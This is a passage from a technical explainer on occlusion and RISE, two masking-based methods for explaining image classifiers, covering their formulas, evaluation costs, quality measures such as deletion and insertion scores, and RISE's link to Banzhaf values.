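# Occlusion and RISE: explaining image classifiers by masking parts of the image

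## How masking an image can explain a classifier's decision

Occlusion and RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) are two methods for finding which parts of an image a classifier relies on. Both cover part of the image, run the classifier on what remains, and record the output. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus introduced occlusion in 2014, using a patch that slides across the image. RISE, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced in 2018, uses thousands of random masks instead.

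The reasoning behind Occlusion and RISE is much older than neural networks. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) counts 26 explanation methods that remove part of a model's input, and connects them to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which you remove one circumstance, keep the others fixed, and see whether the effect disappears.

### The score and the map

An image classifier is a function $f$ that takes an image $x$ and returns a number for each class. The score, $f(x)$, is the number for the class being explained. It is usually a probability from softmax, a final step that turns the network's raw outputs into positive numbers that add up to one. Some papers explain the raw output instead, including the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026). The choice can matter because a softmax probability also depends on the outputs for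 the other classes. For example, covering the dog in a photo of a dog and a cat may raise the probability of "cat", even though the cat is unchanged.

An attribution map is an image-sized grid of numbers that measure how much each pixel or region of a given image matters to the classifier's score for a given class. Petsiuk and colleagues open with a photo of several sheep in which ResNet50, a widely used network, detected a cow. Their map for "cow" was brightest on the one black sheep, and they suggest that the training data may have included few black sheep. In a second photo, of two birds, the network gave "bird" 100% and "person" 39% (it evidently scores each class separately, so the figures need not add up to 100). The map for "person" mostly highlighted the bird on the left.

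One image can have a different map for each class, and these maps don't describe the classifier's behaviour on other images. Sarpong and Commey argue that an attribution has meaning only relative to the choices behind it. For masking methods, these are mainly the pattern of the masks and what replaces the hidden pixels.

### Masks and fills

Most classifiers accept only a complete image, so there is no way to simply leave a pixel out. Something has to stand in its place. A mask $m$ is a grid of values from 0 (pixel hidden) to 1 (pixel shown), and the fill $b$ is the replacement content, itself an image of the same size. The classifier then receives

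$$m \odot x + (1-m) \odot b,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel.

Suppose an image has four grey pixels with brightness $x = (200, 120, 40, 80)$, on a scale from 0 for black to 255 for white. With a uniform grey fill of 100 and the mask $m = (1, 0, 0.5, 1)$, the masked image is $(200, 100, 70, 80)$. The first and last pixels keep their values, and the second takes the fill value. The third is halfway between its original value and the fill, at $0.5 \times 40 + 0.5 \times 100 = 70$. Mask values between 0 and 1 allow soft edges, as in RISE.

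With a black fill, $b$ is zero everywhere, so the formula reduces to $m \odot x$, which is how Petsiuk and colleagues write it. The third pixel would then have brightness 20. Black, grey, blurred and generated fills can give different maps of the same image.

Each run of the classifier on one image, masked or not, is an evaluation. Evaluations are the unit of cost for everything that follows.

### Hiding a region, or showing it

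There are two different things to measure with masked images, and the two methods differ on exactly this point. Occlusion measures how much score the classifier loses without a region. RISE measures how well the classifier does, on average, when the region is visible and much of the rest may not be. Covert and colleagues put the two side by side as formulas. If $u(S)$ is the score with only the regions in the set $S$ visible, and $D$ is the set of all regions, then region $i$ receives

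$$a_i = u(D) - u(D \setminus \{i\}) \quad \text{(occlusion)}, \qquad a_i = \mathbb{E}[\,u(S) \mid i \in S\,] \quad \text{(RISE)}.$$

The second expression is the mean score over random masks that leave $i$ visible.

These can disagree badly. Suppose an image has four regions, A to D. A holds a dog's head and B its body, while C and D are lawn. Suppose also that the classifier gives "dog" a score of 0.9 whenever A or B is visible, and 0.1 when neither is. There are 16 ways of hiding or showing four regions, and if all are equally likely the two formulas give these values:

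| Region | Score lost by hiding it alone | Mean score when it is visible |
|---|---|---|
| A (head) | 0 | 0.9 |
| B (body) | 0 | 0.9 |
| C (lawn) | 0 | 0.7 |
| D (lawn) | 0 | 0.7 |

Hiding the head costs nothing, since the body is still there, and hiding the body costs nothing for the same reason. The first map is blank, although the classifier plainly depends on the dog. The second map does separate dog from lawn. (The lawn's 0.7 comes from the fact that three quarters of the masks that show C also show at least one part of the dog: $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$.)

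If the classifier instead needs the head and body together, hiding either one drops the score by 0.8 and hiding lawn still doesn't change it, so occlusion gives a very clear map. The mean-when-visible values become 0.5 for the dog and 0.3 for the lawn. They are in the right order, but the contrast is much weaker than in the occlusion map.

The lawn has no influence on either classifier, but the second formula never gives it a zero. RISE's values are therefore useful for comparing regions within a map, but a single value means little on its own. Subtracting the mean score over the masks that hide the region would fix this. In the first example, that mean is also 0.7 for C, so the difference is zero. Covert and colleagues identify this difference as the Banzhaf value from cooperative game theory and note that RISE uses only its first term.

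Neither map can show that the head or the body alone is enough, because each map has only one number per region. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) describes this reduction to one score per region as the remaining weakness of perturbation methods, which include occlusion and RISE.

### Explaining a model from outside

The two formulas use only the classifier's input images and output scores, so they are suitable for a model whose weights are private. *UNBOX* (2026), which proposes a language-based method for the same situation, describes the typical case as a model available only through an API (an interface for sending queries over a network), with no view of its architecture, parameters or training data. The API must return the score and not just the predicted label, because most masks change the score without changing the predicted class.

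Masking methods use only a classifier's inputs and outputs, so a user can apply them to a different kind of network without rewriting them. This saves work even when the network's weights are available. *Do Transformers Understand Ancient Roman Coin Motifs Better than CNNs?* (2026) gives this portability as the attraction of such black-box tools, and adds that they can take longer to run.

White-box methods use the network's internals. A gradient map takes the derivative of the score with respect to every input pixel, $\partial f / \partial x_i$, which requires running the network backwards through all its layers. Grad-CAM, probably the best-known white-box method for image networks, takes the feature maps at a chosen layer, weights each by the average gradient of the score, adds them up and discards negative values. Fleuret's lecture code in *Visualizing the processing in the input* does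 this by attaching hooks to the last convolutional stage of VGG19 to capture both the feature maps and their gradients. These methods are fast because one forward and one backward pass produce a whole map. But a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes to the image, which can be misleading. Sarpong and Commey give the example $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$, where the slope is about 0.034, so the input looks nearly irrelevant. Yet setting the input to zero, as a mask with a black fill would, lowers the output by 0.993.

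### Resolution, coverage and the number of evaluations

Masking methods have no such shortcut to a map, so the main design problem is how to use classifier evaluations well. Resolution is the size of the smallest region that a method can give its own value. Coverage is how often the masks hide or show each pixel, and in how many combinations with other pixels. Improving either usually requires more evaluations.

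Fleuret points out that occlusion takes one forward pass per position of the patch, and that ideally there would be a position for every pixel. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, that means 50,176 evaluations for a single map. Moving the patch several pixels at a time takes fewer. When Petsiuk and colleagues ran occlusion for comparison, they used a patch 64 pixels wide and moved it 8 pixels at a time. If the patch stays inside the image, it has 21 positions in each direction, so the map takes 441 evaluations, plus one for the intact image. The map has lower resolution, however, because each evaluation measures the effect of hiding a block that covers about 8% of the image.

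In this set-up, the patch covers a pixel near the centre in 64 of the 441 positions, but a corner pixel in only one. It also hides each pixel only together with its neighbours, so it never hides, for example, the top left and the bottom right of the image at the same time, which is the kind of combination that would have exposed the dog in the first example above.

Testing every possible mask is infeasible. Even the coarse 7 by 7 grid that Petsiuk and colleagues used for RISE has $2^{49}$ combinations of hidden and visible cells, or about 560 trillion. They instead sampled 4,000 masks for the VGG16 network and 8,000 for ResNet50. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (2026) still lists the large number of altered images needed for each explanation as the drawback of perturbation methods.

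### Measuring whether a map is any good

There is no answer key for attribution maps, because nobody knows in advance which pixels a network uses. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two measures that get around this by testing the map against the classifier itself. The deletion score works as follows:

1. Rank the pixels from the highest value in the map to the lowest.
2. Run the classifier on the intact image and note the score.
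3. Replace the next batch of pixels in the ranking with a constant value, run the classifier again and note the new score.
4. Repeat until none of the original pixels remain.
5. Plot the score against the fraction of pixels removed, and take the area under the curve.

A low area is good. If the map has found what the classifier depends on, the score collapses early.

The first dog classifier is simple enough to do by hand, removing one region at a time. The map from the mean-when-visible formula puts A and B first, so the regions go in the order A, B, C, D. The score starts at 0.9, stays there after A goes, and drops to 0.1 once B has gone too. The curve therefore runs 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1. Each step covers a quarter of the image, and averaging the scores at the two ends of each step gives

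$$0.25 \times (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.4.$$

A map that ranked the lawn first would produce the values 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, for an area of 0.8. The blank map from occlusion has no ranking, so its deletion score would be 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, depending on how the software breaks ties.

The insertion score instead starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in the map's order, most important first. Here a larger area is better, because the classifier's score should rise early. If the blurred dog photo scores 0.1, the order A, B, C, D gives scores of 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, and an area of 0.8.

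Insertion starts from a blurred canvas because restoring pixels onto a plain one creates more sharp edges, which can form a misleading outline. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval region that a classifier might label a balloon. Deletion uses a plain fill because blurring a small area removes too little, since a good classifier can often infer the missing detail from the surroundings.

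*RISE* compared four methods using ResNet50 and ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. Their average scores ranged from 0.108 to 0.142 for deletion and from 0.66 to 0.73 for insertion. Both measures are still used, and *Learn to Rank* (2026) reports them with masked pixels replaced by black, the mean colour or a blurred version of the image. However, a heavily edited photo is unlike anything in the training data, which may account for part of the drop in the classifier's score.

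The pointing game instead compares the map with human judgement. Petsiuk and colleagues credit it to *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016). It checks whether the highest point of the map lies on the annotated object, which in Petsiuk and colleagues' version means inside a box that a person has drawn around it. If so, the image counts as a hit. The accuracy for a class is the share of its images that are hits, and the final score is the average over classes. If 8 of 10 dog photos and 5 of 10 cat photos were hits, the score would be 65%.

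### When a correct map misses the object

The pointing game assumes that the classifier relies on the same parts of an image as a person would, which is sometimes false. Petsiuk and colleagues give the examples of a car on a road and a cow on grass. If the network has learned to recognise cars partly by the road beneath them, a correct map may well peak on the road. The pointing game counts this as a miss, but the deletion score rewards the map because removing the road lowers the classifier's score for "car".

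The opposite error is harder to notice. A map can highlight the car when the network is using the road, and it will still score a hit and look convincing to anyone who checks it by eye. Sarpong and Commey distinguish plausibility, which is agreement with human annotations, from faithfulness, which is agreement with what the model does, and warn that measures based on bounding boxes conflate the two.

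High pointing accuracy is good evidence for a map only if there is already some reason to think that the classifier relies on objects. If the map peaks on the road instead of the car, either the map is wrong or the classifier depends on the background. Someone with access to the classifier can check by covering the road, leaving the car in view, and running the image again.

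## The sliding grey square of Zeiler and Fergus

Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether a network that labels a photo correctly has located the object or is relying on its surroundings. Covering one part of a photo and rerunning the classifier tests only that part, so in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (preprint 2013, conference version 2014) they repeated the test across the whole image with a grey square and drew the results as a map.

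Their network had eight layers, ended in a softmax, and took images of 224 by 224 pixels. They had trained it on the 1.3 million photos of ImageNet 2012, which has 1,000 classes. They moved the square over three test photos and recorded the following at each position:

- the probability of the correct class;
- the most probable class;
- the activity of one feature map in layer 5, the last convolutional layer.

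A feature map is the grid of outputs from one learned filter, and layer 5 has 256 of them. Zeiler and Fergus chose the map that responded most strongly to the intact photo and summed its values. They also ran the network in reverse, from the feature map back to the image, to draw the pattern that had activated it. They used occlusion to check these drawings. When the square covered the region in the drawing, the sum fell sharply, as it should if the drawing is accurate.

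### Three photos

The first photo shows a Pomeranian with a ball. The probability of "Pomeranian" dropped significantly when the square covered the dog's face, and the strongest layer-5 feature map also responded to the face. The most probable class stayed "Pomeranian" for most positions of the square, but it changed to "tennis ball" when the square covered the face but not the ball.

A map of the most probable class is easy to misread. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) points out that the colour at each place shows which class is most probable when that place is covered. The area coloured "tennis ball" is therefore over the dog's face, and the ball is somewhere else. Covering the face removed evidence for a dog without adding any for a ball, and removing that evidence raises the softmax probabilities of the other classes.

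In the second photo, the correct class is "car wheel". Text on the car produced the strongest layer-5 feature, but the class probability was most sensitive to covering the wheel. A strong internal response is therefore a poor guide to what the decision depends on. The other labels that ranked first for at least one position of the square were "racer", "cab" and "police van", all whole vehicles.

The third photo, of an Afghan hound, contains several objects. The strongest feature map responded to faces, while the class probability depended on the dog. Zeiler and Fergus attribute the difference to the classifier's use of many feature maps at once. The key to the map of the most probable class lists ten labels, including "Irish setter", "mortarboard", "academic gown" and "ice lolly". *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* treats the confusion with "ice lolly"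 as a sign that the network needs further investigation. The confusion may be less alarming than it looks, because the colour scale for the probability of "Afghan hound" ends at 0.25. The classifier was therefore never confident about this photo, and a small change in probability could make another label the most probable.

Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the network was clearly localising the objects. The maps support this for the three photos, but that is weak evidence about 1,000 classes, and the paper doesn't explain how the photos were chosen. It also describes a layer-5 feature map that responds to grass in the background, not to the objects in front. The network evidently also represents surroundings, and some classes may depend on them.

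In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) tested a scene classifier on images in which people had outlined every object. They removed the objects one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal lowered the score least, and stopped when the network got the scene wrong. The bed remained in 87% of the bedrooms, the wall in 28% and the window in 21%. Paintings remained in 81% of the art galleries. Objects therefore seem to be important evidence for this network even when the class is a kind of place. Unlike the sliding square, this procedure keeps earlier regions hidden while it removes the next, so it can detect evidence that appears in two places.

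The preprint has a second masking experiment, which the conference version leaves out. Zeiler and Fergus took five photos of dogs facing the camera and covered the same part of the face in each, for example the left eye. They then compared which internal features rose and which fell. If the network treats all left eyes alike, covering them should change its features in a similar way from dog to dog. At layer 5, the disagreement between dogs was 0.067 for the right eye, 0.069 for the left eye and 0.079 for the nose, against 0.107 for random parts of the dog. At layer 7 the gap had almost disappeared (0.068 to 0.069, against 0.073), perhaps because the upper layers distinguish between breeds. The sample is tiny, but the experiment shows that masking can be used to study any quantity inside a network as well as its final score.

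### The procedure and its cost

*A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes the square as moving with a fixed step from left to right and top to bottom. Written out in full, occlusion works like this:

1. Run the classifier on the intact image and note the score.
2. Put a square of fill, $w$ pixels on a side, in the top left corner.
3. Run the classifier on the covered image and subtract the new score from the original one.
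4. Restore the image, move the square $s$ pixels to the right, and repeat step 3. At the end of a row, return to the left edge and move down $s$ pixels.
5. When the square has reached the bottom right, turn the recorded drops into an image-sized map.

The side of the square, $w$, is the window, and the step, $s$, is the stride. If the mask $m_k$ is 0 inside the square at position $k$ and 1 everywhere else, the drop at that position is

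$$d_k = f(x) - f\big(m_k \odot x + (1-m_k) \odot b\big).$$

The review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) gives the same formula with a fill of zero, and notes that the hidden region can be as small as a single pixel. A positive $d_k$ means the region supports the class, while a negative one means covering the region raised the score, which can happen when it contains evidence for a competing class.

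Colours are not consistent between papers. Zeiler and Fergus plotted the probability that remains, so important regions are low and blue. *Grad-CAM* (2016), which introduced the white-box method of that name, compares its results with occlusion maps that also use blue for a fall in the score, and red for a rise. An older version of MONAI, a software library for medical imaging, returns the original probability minus the new one, so important regions have high values.

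For an image $H$ pixels wide and high, the left edge of the square can be at 0, $s$, $2s$ and so on, up to $H-w$. The number of covered images is therefore

$$\left(\left\lfloor \frac{H-w}{s} \right\rfloor + 1\right)^2,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. The intact image adds one more evaluation. For $H = 224$:

| Window $w$ | Stride $s$ | Positions per side | Covered images |
|---|---|---|---|
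| 64 | 8 | 21 | 441 |
| 64 | 4 | 41 | 1,681 |
| 32 | 8 | 25 | 625 |
| 16 | 16 | 14 | 196 |
| 8 | 8 | 28 | 784 |
| 8 | 1 | 217 | 47,089 |

The number of evaluations depends mostly on the stride. Halving the stride from 8 to 4 almost quadruples it, while halving the window from 64 to 32 raises it by about 40%. Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, write that hiding patches instead of single pixels divides the computation by the area of the patch. That is true when the patches sit side by side. Patches of 8 by 8 pixels then take 784 evaluations, a 64th of the 50,176 needed to hide each pixel separately. If the same patch moves one pixel at a time, it takes only about 6% fewer evaluations than hiding single pixels.

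Zeiler and Fergus don't give the size of their square or its stride in either version of the paper, so nobody can reproduce their maps exactly or work out how many evaluations the maps took.

### Overlaps and borders

When the stride is smaller than the window, several squares cover the same pixel, so there is more than one way to turn the drops in score into a map.

The simplest option is not to combine the results. Zeiler and Fergus plotted each result against the position of the square, so every point in their maps comes from one evaluation. With a 64-pixel window and a stride of 8, this gives a 21 by 21 grid of values, which must be enlarged to fit the image. Each value belongs at the centre of its square. If the squares stay inside the image, the centres start 32 pixels from the edge, and about half of the image's area lies outside the outermost centres.

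The alternative is to give each pixel the sum or the mean of the drops from all the squares that covered it. Captum, a library of explanation methods, uses the mean. The two differ most near the borders, where fewer squares overlap. If every position of the square lowers the score by exactly 0.1, the mean is correctly 0.1 everywhere. With the same window and stride, the sum is 6.4 in the middle 112 by 112 pixels, a quarter of the image, where 64 squares overlap. It falls to 0.8 halfway along an edge and 0.1 in the corner, so the map has a bright centre that comes entirely from the geometry.

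Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so a summed map can look convincing merely because it favours the centre. Taking the mean removes this bias, although a corner pixel's value still depends on a single evaluation.

A sum can also produce a false pattern away from the borders. The documentation of xaitk-saliency's *SlidingWindow*, a tool for generating such masks, warns that coverage is uneven unless the stride divides the window exactly. The default window is 50 pixels and the default stride is 20, so two or three squares cover an interior pixel along each axis, which makes 4, 6 or 9 squares in all. The sum would then show a regular grid even if every drop were the same. If the stride is larger than the window, the squares miss some strips of the image entirely.

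Uncovered strips can also appear at the right and bottom edges. With those defaults and a 224-pixel image, squares that stay inside the image have nine positions along each side, and the last one ends 14 pixels short of the edge, leaving about 12% of the image uncovered. If the software fills the gap with zeros, the strip will look unimportant even though it was never tested. Captum instead continues until it has covered the whole image, cutting off the last square at the border. In this example, that adds a tenth position along each side, where the square is cut to 44 pixels, and raises the number of evaluations from 81 to 100.

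*Grad-CAM* added a margin of zeros around the images so that the map would be as large as the photo. When the square is centred on a corner pixel, three quarters of it lies outside the photo, so the drop there comes from hiding a much smaller region and isn't quite comparable with the drops in the middle.

### What the size of the square can reveal

Suppose the score falls by 0.4 whenever the square covers one small spot near the centre of the image, and nothing else matters. With a 64-pixel window, a stride of 8 and the mean of the drops, the spot gets 0.4. A pixel 32 pixels to its right gets 0.2, because half of the squares that cover it also cover the spot. The map shows a soft patch about 120 pixels across, more than half the width of the image. A second important spot 40 pixels away would merge with it. With a 16-pixel window and the same stride, the patch is 24 pixels across and the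 two spots are easy to tell apart.

The small square has a different problem. It may not reveal any important region. If a dog's face is 64 pixels wide and high, an 8-pixel square covers less than 2% of it at a time. The rest of the face is usually enough for recognition, so the score hardly changes wherever the square is placed.

In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) tested grey squares of different sizes on a photo. The map focused on the main subject only when the squares were large. They attribute this to the network being nonlinear, because the effect of removing many pixels together then differs from the sum of the effects of removing each one. This is only one photo, though, and readers have to judge the maps by eye. They also warn that people tend to prefer explanations that match their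 expectations, and most people expect a map centred on the main subject.

Their numerical test is stronger evidence. It uses the smallest possible window, one pixel, with zero as the fill, and asks whether the resulting values can be added up. For a set $S$ of $n$ pixels, the comparison is between

$$\sum_{i \in S} a_i \quad \text{and} \quad f(x) - f(x_{S=0}),$$

where $a_i$ is the drop from removing pixel $i$ alone and $x_{S=0}$ is the image with the whole set removed. If the classifier were linear, $f(x) = \sum_i c_i x_i + c_0$, removing pixel $i$ would cost $c_i x_i$ and removing the set would cost the sum of these terms, so the two sides would always be equal. Ancona and colleagues prove that a nonlinear classifier must break the equality for some sets, and that this also holds for the four gradient-based methods they studied. As in the example of the dog's head and body, one number per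 region cannot describe how regions interact.

They measured how badly the sums fail in practice by drawing 100 random sets of pixels of each size from an image, calculating the correlation between the two sides, and averaging over about a thousand images per dataset. The classifiers ranged from small networks for handwritten digits to Inception V3, a large network for photos. The correlation is perfect by construction for single pixels, and it fell steadily in every experiment as the sets grew.

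Ancona and colleagues removed pixels from an image of a handwritten zero in order of importance, once as ranked by one-pixel occlusion and once as ranked by Integrated Gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one. Occlusion's order changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels the order from Integrated Gradients had the larger effect. Occlusion had found the pixels that matter most individually but was worse at finding groups that matter together.

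The size of the square therefore affects what the map measures as well as how sharp it is. A map made with 8-pixel squares measures the effect of hiding 8-pixel squares, and adding up its values will not in general predict the effect of hiding a 64-pixel region. Even a large square hides only one place at a time, so the map can still miss evidence that appears in two places.

Papers that need a single size usually pick a compromise. *Grad-CAM* compares squares 10, 15, 25, 35, 45 and 90 pixels wide on a photo with the class "tiger cat", and 35 looked like a good balance between sharp and smooth. A 35-pixel square covers about 2.4% of a 224-by-224-pixel image. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) also compromises when it applies occlusion to recordings of brain activity, using windows of 50 time steps that overlap by half. It gives the same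 two reasons for avoiding extremes: large windows hide local detail, and small ones may not disturb a pattern that is spread out in time.

Both choices are mostly a matter of judgement. Comparing maps made with two window sizes would be safer. At a stride of 8, a 16-pixel and a 64-pixel window together require 1,170 covered images, far fewer than one map with a stride of 1. A region that appears only in the large-window map probably contains evidence spread over an area too large for the small square to hide.

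### A small square for looking inside the network

A small occluder can work well for measuring something other than the class score. Zhou and colleagues used one to measure the receptive fields of units, which are single artificial neurons. A unit's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect its output. The network's design determines the field's maximum size, but the part that noticeably affects the output may be smaller.

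They started with 200,000 images and selected the ones that activated a given unit most strongly. They then slid an 11-by-11 patch of random pixels across each image at a stride of 3 and recorded how much the unit's activation changed at each position. This took about 5,000 copies of each image, close to the 5,184 that the formula gives for an image 224 pixels wide. Finally, they shifted the maps of these changes to put the unit's location in the centre, and averaged them.

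In the first pooling layer of their scene network, the measured fields averaged 17.8 pixels wide, close to the theoretical 19. The gap widened with depth. In the last pooling layer, after the fifth convolutional layer, the theoretical width was 195 pixels, but the measured average was 72.0, with a spread of 20.0. A network with the same design, trained on ImageNet, gave almost the same figures.

An 11-pixel patch covers only about 2% of a field 72 pixels wide, so it is perhaps surprising that the method works. It probably helps that the method records a unit's activation, which can change measurably while the class probability stays close to 1, and that it averages over many images, which removes much of the noise from any single one.

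The measured fields may also help explain why large squares did better in the comparison by Ancona and colleagues. If the deeper units of a network respond to regions about 70 pixels wide, a 64-pixel square can hide most of such a region, but a 10-pixel square can't. However, the two papers used different networks, and neither tested this explanation.

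## RISE: averaging thousands of random masks

A sliding square hides one part of the photo at a time. RISE instead makes thousands of copies of the photo, each with about half of it hidden in scattered pieces that differ from copy to copy. A single copy's score means little because so much of the image is missing. But if a region matters to the classifier, the copies that show it should score higher on average than the copies that hide it.

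### From an average to a sum of masks

Let $M$ be a random mask that shows or hides each pixel, with a black fill, so that the classifier receives $x \odot M$. Petsiuk and colleagues define the importance of a pixel $\lambda$ as the expected score when that pixel is visible:

$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x \odot M) \mid M(\lambda) = 1\big].$$

Taken literally, this would require a separate batch of masks for every pixel. A little algebra makes one batch enough for the whole image. First, write the expectation as a sum over all possible masks $m$ and apply the definition of conditional probability:

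$$S(\lambda) = \frac{1}{P[M(\lambda)=1]} \sum_m f(x \odot m)\, P[M=m,\ M(\lambda)=1].$$

If $m$ hides the pixel, the joint probability on the right is zero. If $m$ shows it, the joint probability is simply $P[M=m]$. Multiplying $P[M=m]$ by $m(\lambda)$, which is 0 or 1, covers both cases. Since $P[M(\lambda)=1]$ is also the mean of $M(\lambda)$, the result is

$$S(\lambda) = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}[M(\lambda)]} \sum_m f(x \odot m)\, m(\lambda)\, P[M=m].$$

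Each mask's score in this sum is the same for every pixel, so the whole map is a weighted sum of the masks, with each mask weighted by its score times its probability.

There are far too many masks to add up, so RISE draws $N$ of them at random and uses the estimate

$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M(\lambda)]} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x \odot M_i)\, M_i(\lambda).$$

The factor $P[M=m]$ drops out because likely masks appear more often in the sample. RISE multiplies each mask by its score, sums the results, and divides by $N$ times the keep probability $p$.

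Take the dog photo with four regions again: the head (A), the body (B) and two pieces of lawn (C and D). The classifier gives "dog" a score of 0.9 if the head or the body is visible and 0.1 otherwise. Suppose RISE draws only four masks, with $p = 0.5$:

| Mask | A | B | C | D | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

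The scores for the masks that show A add up to 2.7. Dividing by $4 \times 0.5 = 2$ gives 1.35. B gets 0.45, and C and D get 0.5 each. The exact values are 0.9 for A and B and 0.7 for C and D, so this estimate is poor. A's value is higher than any score the classifier can give, and the body ranks below the lawn. Both errors are due to chance. Each region should appear in two masks on average, but A appears in three and B in only one. With 8,000 masks, a region appears in about 4,000, give or take 45, so the count is typically off by about 1%.

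The same evaluations also give a map for every other class, because the classifier returns the scores for all classes at once. Sarpong and Commey describe RISE as "embarrassingly parallel", which means no evaluation depends on the result of another. Someone with enough hardware can run thousands at the same time, although the total computation stays the same.

### How RISE makes its masks

The derivation holds for any random masks, but Petsiuk and colleagues give two reasons against tossing a coin for every pixel. Slight changes to pixel values can change a network's score a lot, so an image with scattered black dots may get a score that has little to do with its content. A 224-by-224-pixel image also has $2^{50{,}176}$ such masks, and a larger set of possible masks requires more samples for a good estimate.

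RISE instead builds each mask from a coarse grid:

1. Draw a grid of 7 by 7 cells, showing each cell with probability $p = 0.5$.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 pixels with bilinear interpolation.
3. Cut out an area of 224 by 224 pixels at a random position.

In general, the enlarged mask is $(h+1)\lfloor H/h \rfloor$ pixels on a side, where $h$ is the grid size and $H$ is the side of the image. Here that is $8 \times 32 = 256$, which leaves 32 spare pixels along each axis for the random shift.

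Bilinear interpolation gives each pixel a weighted average of the values at the four nearest cell centres, with nearer centres counting more. Halfway between a shown cell and a hidden one, the mask is 0.5 and the pixel keeps half its brightness. A quarter of the way from the shown cell to the hidden one, the mask is 0.75. These gradual transitions don't add sharp edges to the image, which the classifier could respond to as if they were the outline of an object. They also make the map smooth, because the map is a sum of masks.

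Petsiuk and colleagues say only that the random shift allows more flexible masking. Without it, the cells would sit in the same places in every mask, and 49 numbers would determine the map. The shift moves the cells by up to 32 pixels horizontally and vertically, so an eye that straddles two cells in one mask can fall inside a single cell in another. However, it doesn't make the hidden pieces smaller. The paper gives the cell size as 32 pixels, but seven cells stretched over 256 pixels are each about 37 pixels wide.

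*Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models* (2020), which builds on RISE, presents random sampling and interpolation as optimisations of the exact method. Interpolation, the step that enlarges the masks, also changes what the map measures. Covert and colleagues have to ignore this step to get the mean score over copies in which a pixel is visible. With the soft masks that interpolation produces, the formula gives a weighted mean in which a copy that shows the pixel at half brightness counts half as much as one that shows it fully.

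The coin tosses also determine how much of the photo stays visible. On average, a grid shows 24.5 of its 49 cells, and about 95% of grids show between 18 and 31. A RISE map therefore describes how the classifier behaves on photos that are roughly half hidden. A 64-pixel occlusion square leaves about 92% of the photo untouched, so a RISE map and an occlusion map can differ even if both are accurate.

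### The constant offset

RISE implicitly compares the copies that show a region with those that hide it, and its map combines that comparison with a constant.

Let $E_1$ be the mean score when a given cell is visible and $E_0$ the mean score when it is hidden. Ignoring the soft edges, RISE assigns the cell the value $S = E_1$. The mean score over all masks is

$$\mathbb{E}[f] = p\,E_1 + (1-p)\,E_0,$$

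and subtracting this from $E_1$ gives

$$S - \mathbb{E}[f] = (1-p)(E_1 - E_0).$$

Since $\mathbb{E}[f]$ is the same for every cell, a RISE map is a constant plus the scaled difference between showing and hiding each cell. This constant is why the lawn received 0.7 instead of zero in the first dog example. If the classifier stays confident with half of the photo missing, the whole map has high values, including the sky and the grass. A similar identity holds for soft masks, where the right-hand side becomes the covariance between the score and the mask value at the pixel, divided by the mean mask value.

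The average of the $N$ scores estimates $\mathbb{E}[f]$, so subtracting it from the map removes the offset without further evaluations. In the XAITK library, *RISEScoring* has an optional correction, called de-biasing, that is based on the masking probability. *RISEStack*, the library's complete RISE tool, turns this correction on by default.

Subtracting a constant doesn't change the order of the pixels, so it has no effect on deletion, insertion or the pointing game, but it makes individual values easier to interpret. After the subtraction, a negative value means that the classifier's score is lower, on average, when the region is visible. In the raw map, such a region only looks a little darker than the background.

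### The link to voting theory

If the cells are independent and $p = 0.5$, the difference $E_1 - E_0$ is the Banzhaf value. Every combination of the other cells is then equally likely, whether or not the cell in question is visible. The difference is therefore the average amount that cell $i$ adds to the score, taken over all combinations $S$ of the other cells:

$$\psi_i = \frac{1}{2^{d-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \big[u(S \cup \{i\}) - u(S)\big].$$

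Here $D$ is the set of all $d$ cells and $u(S)$ is the score with only the cells in $S$ visible. The Banzhaf value generalises an index from the 1960s that measures a voter's power by how often their vote turns a losing coalition into a winning one. In RISE, the cells are the voters and the classifier's score is the outcome.

At $p = 0.5$, the offset identity becomes $S_i = \mathbb{E}[f] + \tfrac{1}{2}\psi_i$. With enough masks, RISE therefore ranks the cells in the same order as the Banzhaf value. Covert and colleagues point out that the Banzhaf value wasn't the motivation for RISE.

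Banzhaf values don't generally add up to the total change in score. Suppose any one of three cells is enough to raise the score from 0.1 to 0.9. Each cell makes a difference only when the other two are hidden, which happens a quarter of the time, so each has a Banzhaf value of $0.25 \times 0.8 = 0.2$. The three values add up to 0.6, but showing all three cells raises the score by 0.8. The Shapley value, a related measure that weights the combinations differently, gives each cell a third of 0.8. So a region's RISE value, even without the offset, isn't its share of the score.

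### Two classifiers with the same map

The offset identity also shows something about the dog photo that is hard to see in the raw values. The table compares the classifier that needs either the head or the body with one that needs both.

| | Head or body is enough | Head and body both needed |
|---|---|---|
| RISE value of head or body | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| RISE value of lawn | 0.7 | 0.3 |
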